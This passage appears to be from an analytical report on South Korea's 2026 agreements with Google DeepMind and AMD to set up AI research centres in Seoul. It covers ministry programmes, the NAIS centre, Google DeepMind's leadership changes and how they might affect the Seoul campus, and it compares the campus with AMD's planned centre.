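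Around the end of May, the ministry reviewed its progress towards making Korea a top-three AI power and said it was continuing to cooperate with OpenAI, Nvidia and Google DeepMind, DigitalToday reported in *MSIT says it has laid groundwork for South Korea to become a top 3 AI power*. The ministry evidently still considered the relationship active a month after the signing, though "cooperation" could mean joint research or only correspondence. If the joint working group has kept to its schedule, it has met at least twice since April, and it may have chosen projects that neither side has announced.

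Meanwhile, the ministry launched the first projects in its own new programme for AI in science and technology at a meeting on 4 June, as Jeong Jong-o reported in *AI 모델 개발→과학기술 연구혁신 가속화* (2026). Laboratories have traditionally relied on researchers' experience and a lot of trial and error. The ministry wants AI to take over part of that work by analysing large amounts of data and predicting how complex systems behave. Google's tools would suit the programme, but Google isn't known to be taking part.

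On 10 November the ministry held a seminar in Seoul on carrying out the K-Moonshot roadmap, which ministers had approved in September. According to Song, the ministry promised to standardise research data, open them to more users and build more computing infrastructure. This would also help Google's Korean partners, because hospital records that describe the same disease in different ways are hard to use for testing a model like AlphaGenome. But the promise also suggests that many of the data weren't ready in November.

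KAIST, one of the two universities Google DeepMind named in April, agreed to set up a joint laboratory with Nvidia three months later. Kim Young-jun (2026) reported in *KAIST·엔비디아, 'AI 공동연구소' 설립한다* that the laboratory would develop AI agents suited to the Korean language and Korean industries. The Nvidia plan has a research subject and a host department, while Google's research plan with KAIST isn't yet known to have either.

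Google and KAIST already work together on the AI tutor, so any future announcement by them will need to be checked against the April plan. Google (2026) lists the tutor on its Korean page about its economic contribution, alongside work with LG's AI research institute on EXAONE, LG's AI model. More projects like these would fulfil the plan only if they involved scientific research with Google DeepMind or at the campus.

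### The National AI for Science Center

It isn't clear whether NAIS opened in May as planned. At the April signing, Bae Kyung-hoon said it would begin work the following month, The Asia Business Daily reported. NAIS already had a director, who joined the discussion after the ceremony, so preparations must have been fairly advanced. But it had already missed an earlier target of the end of March, so another short delay would not have been surprising.

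NAIS is to run K-Moonshot's shared platform, so a chemist should be able to find data, GPUs and AI models in one place instead of asking each institute. Google DeepMind cited the centre as an example of the government's investment in AI infrastructure and said it looked forward to collaborating as that investment went ahead.

There is no known joint project between NAIS and Google DeepMind. If the centre is running, Korean scientists could start one there before Google's campus is ready, with Google's staff taking part by video, and move some of the work to the campus later.

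The ministry and Google will need to decide which projects belong at NAIS and which at the campus, since both are supposed to host joint research. It would make sense to keep sensitive data and government GPUs at NAIS and Google's resident staff at the campus. Patients might also be more willing to share their records if a Korean public body controlled them. The campus would suit work that depends more on expert help, such as writing a good scorer for AlphaEvolve. Without a division like this, a university could have to negotiate with two organisations for one project.

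### The changes at Google DeepMind

Several well-known researchers had left Google DeepMind by the summer. In June, Seoul Shinmun reported that leading staff were moving to OpenAI and Anthropic, and named John Jumper of AlphaFold and Noam Shazeer, one of the developers of Gemini. According to Kim Mi-jeong, David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, had also left.

On 5 August, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that Hassabis would replace Jeff Dean, who was leaving after 27 years, as chief scientist. ETNews (2026) reported in *구글 '전설' 수석과학자 제프 딘 퇴사* that Hassabis would also chair Google DeepMind and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as its head. Kim Mi-jeong writes that Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but ETNews's version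 fits better with his replacing Dean.

Pichai said the purpose was to shape the future of AGI and science, and Hassabis said he wanted more time for the big picture. The change may have been smaller than it looked, because Kavukcuoglu had reportedly already been running the research organisation while Hassabis focused on how advanced AI affects society.

Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, plans to automate the whole cycle of designing an experiment, running it, analysing the results and choosing the next one. This is very close to what Korea's science ministry wants from an AI scientist. Alphabet is among the company's investors, and its founders include Oriol Vinyals, a senior scientist from Google DeepMind. Google has therefore lost some people who would have been useful advisers on the ministry's AI scientist mission, although the ministry could approach the new company directly.

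Google also reorganised the staff who stayed. Kim Mi-jeong reported that it broke up the Nobel Prize-winning team to strengthen Gemini and set up a group called Code Strike to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in AI coding agents.

On 6 August, Google told employees that it would take over management of some of Google DeepMind's non-technical support teams. Lee Na-yeon (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *구글, AI 개발 고삐 쥔다*, described this as a break with Google's practice of letting the laboratory stay in London and put long-term research ahead of revenue. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Google's California headquarters in 2025 and already reported directly to Pichai.

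The pressure came from Google's competitors. Gemini 3 had briefly put Google ahead in late 2025, but by mid-August its highest-rated model was tied for 11th place in an index of AI models by Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Pichai had promised for June, still hadn't come out. iNews24 likewise described the reorganisation as an attempt to focus the laboratory's resources on Gemini. Lee Seung-gu (2026) reported in *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”* that by the end of November, Kavukcuoglu was telling the *Financial Times* that Google was back among the leaders.

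### Whether these changes weaken the Seoul plan

No known report connects the reorganisation with the Seoul campus, so the arguments on both sides are inference. One concern is that Google may send fewer than ten researchers. Hassabis discussed the researchers with the president in person, but Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, is not known to have committed to sending ten. Each good engineer he sends to Gangnam leaves one fewer to work on Gemini, on which his own success now depends.

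Computing power could also become harder to get. Lee Na-yeon reported that Google's commercial departments expected fewer disputes over how to share it between projects, and they presumably expected to benefit from the new arrangement. A study of Korean rainfall brings in no revenue, and fewer people may now argue for it when someone decides which jobs run first.

The changes to the support teams might delay the plan but would not end it. An international partnership needs people to draft contracts, arrange visits and answer officials' emails. The reports don't specify which teams moved, but if they included the people handling Korea, the ministry may have spent part of the autumn getting to know their replacements.

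There are also good reasons to think the plan is safe. The campus belongs to Google, so closer control from headquarters doesn't take it away from anyone. Closer control may even help, because Kavukcuoglu has also been Google's chief AI architect since 2025, responsible for getting Gemini into its main products, and so can borrow engineers from elsewhere in the company more easily than most laboratory heads.

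Hassabis hasn't left either. As chief scientist and chair, he has a role in the future of science at Google, and with fewer daily duties he could take a closer interest in Seoul. If Kavukcuoglu was already running the research organisation in April, Hassabis may have needed his help to send people even then.

Google DeepMind has also kept releasing scientific tools. WeatherNext 3 came out on 3 September. On 8 September the company published the AlphaGenome Atlas, which lists the predicted molecular effects of about nine billion DNA variants, Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reported in *구글딥마인드, DNA 변이 90억개 AI로 분석*. The human genome has roughly three billion letters, and each could change into any of three others, so there are about nine billion possible single-letter changes. A Korean doctor who finds an unfamiliar variant could look it up in the atlas instead of running the AlphaGenome model.

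These releases are only moderate evidence, because both projects must have started well before August, and a slowdown in science might not show until 2027. AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist are less likely to slow down, since they should improve along with Gemini whatever happens to the biology teams.

The first case seems stronger for the ten researchers, and the second for the campus itself. Google can refit an office floor without taking anyone off Gemini, but it can't send ten capable people abroad without their teams feeling the loss. The most likely harm is therefore that the campus opens roughly on time but with fewer or less senior Google staff than Korea asked for. If Kavukcuoglu is right that Google has caught up with its rivals, he may find it easier to spare people next year.

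### AMD's Korean research centre

The ministry made a similar agreement with the American chipmaker AMD three months after the one with Google DeepMind. Bae and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, signed an MOU in San Francisco on 23 July. Nam reported that AMD was to begin preparing an "AI Center of Excellence" in Korea under the agreement. The center's staff would develop software for AI chips, test computing technology, and do joint research with Korean companies, universities and institutes.

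On 7 October, Su met the second vice-minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, in Seoul to review progress. Hyun (2026) reported in *AMD to establish AI research center in Korea this year, hire hundreds* that AMD now planned to set up the centre by the end of 2026 and hire hundreds of researchers. AMD had also agreed to expand AI computing in Korea with MangoBoost, a local company. Thirteen Korean companies discussed possible cooperation with Su, and the ministry promised to turn their proposals into joint projects.

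| | Google's AI Campus | AMD's AI Center of Excellence |
|---|---|---|
| MOU with the ministry | 27 April, signed by Google DeepMind | 23 July, signed by AMD |
| Main purpose | Research in biology, weather and climate | Software and computing systems for AI chips |
| Deadline | Within 2026, according to the government and Google's staff | End of 2026, according to AMD |
| Size | About 2,000 square metres, with at least ten researchers requested | Hundreds of researchers, with no floor area given |
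| Site | The former Startup Campus in Gangnam, according to the ministry | Undecided in mid-October |
| Latest known progress | Talks in May on adopting two AI systems | Review with the ministry in October and an agreement with MangoBoost |

AMD's plan is much bigger but was further from having a building. In mid-October the Gangnam district government was still competing for the centre, proposing the area around Suseo Station, where it is developing a cluster of robotics companies. Its mayor, Kim Hyeon-ki, said he would stake his life on the bid, according to Park (2026) in *Gangnam goes all out to attract AMD AI research center*. He offered an international school and pleasant housing to attract foreign researchers.

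At ordinary office density, 300 researchers would need 3,000 to 4,000 square metres, up to twice the space Google has. AMD could hardly have found, fitted out and filled an office that size in the 11 weeks left in the year. The centre could still open on time in temporary offices with a small first team, because Su's deadline was for establishing it and the reports don't make clear when AMD will have hired all 300.

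AMD plans to create research jobs in Korea, which should do more to keep AI specialists at home than a few internships. But even 300 jobs would equal only about 3% of the number of Korean AI workers abroad, and some would go to foreigners. Google's campus would be tiny by comparison, but it may be more useful to a Korean biologist or weather forecaster, who would get little direct help from AMD's centre for chip software.

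AMD has a more obvious business reason than Google to follow through. Good software makes customers more likely to buy AMD's chips, and the company wants to combine its processors with specialised AI chips from Korean companies. Researchers in Seoul would be working on things AMD sells. Google may gain useful data and goodwill from a project on typhoons or rare diseases, but its managers would find such a project harder to defend in a bad year.

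The ministry has also followed up more visibly with AMD. It arranged a review with the chief executive 11 weeks after the signing, and the public learned the deadline and approximate number of jobs. More than seven months after Bae and Hassabis signed the Google agreement, no similar public review of it is known. A short joint statement giving the opening date, the number of Google staff and the first research project would take little effort and would let Korean universities plan for next year.
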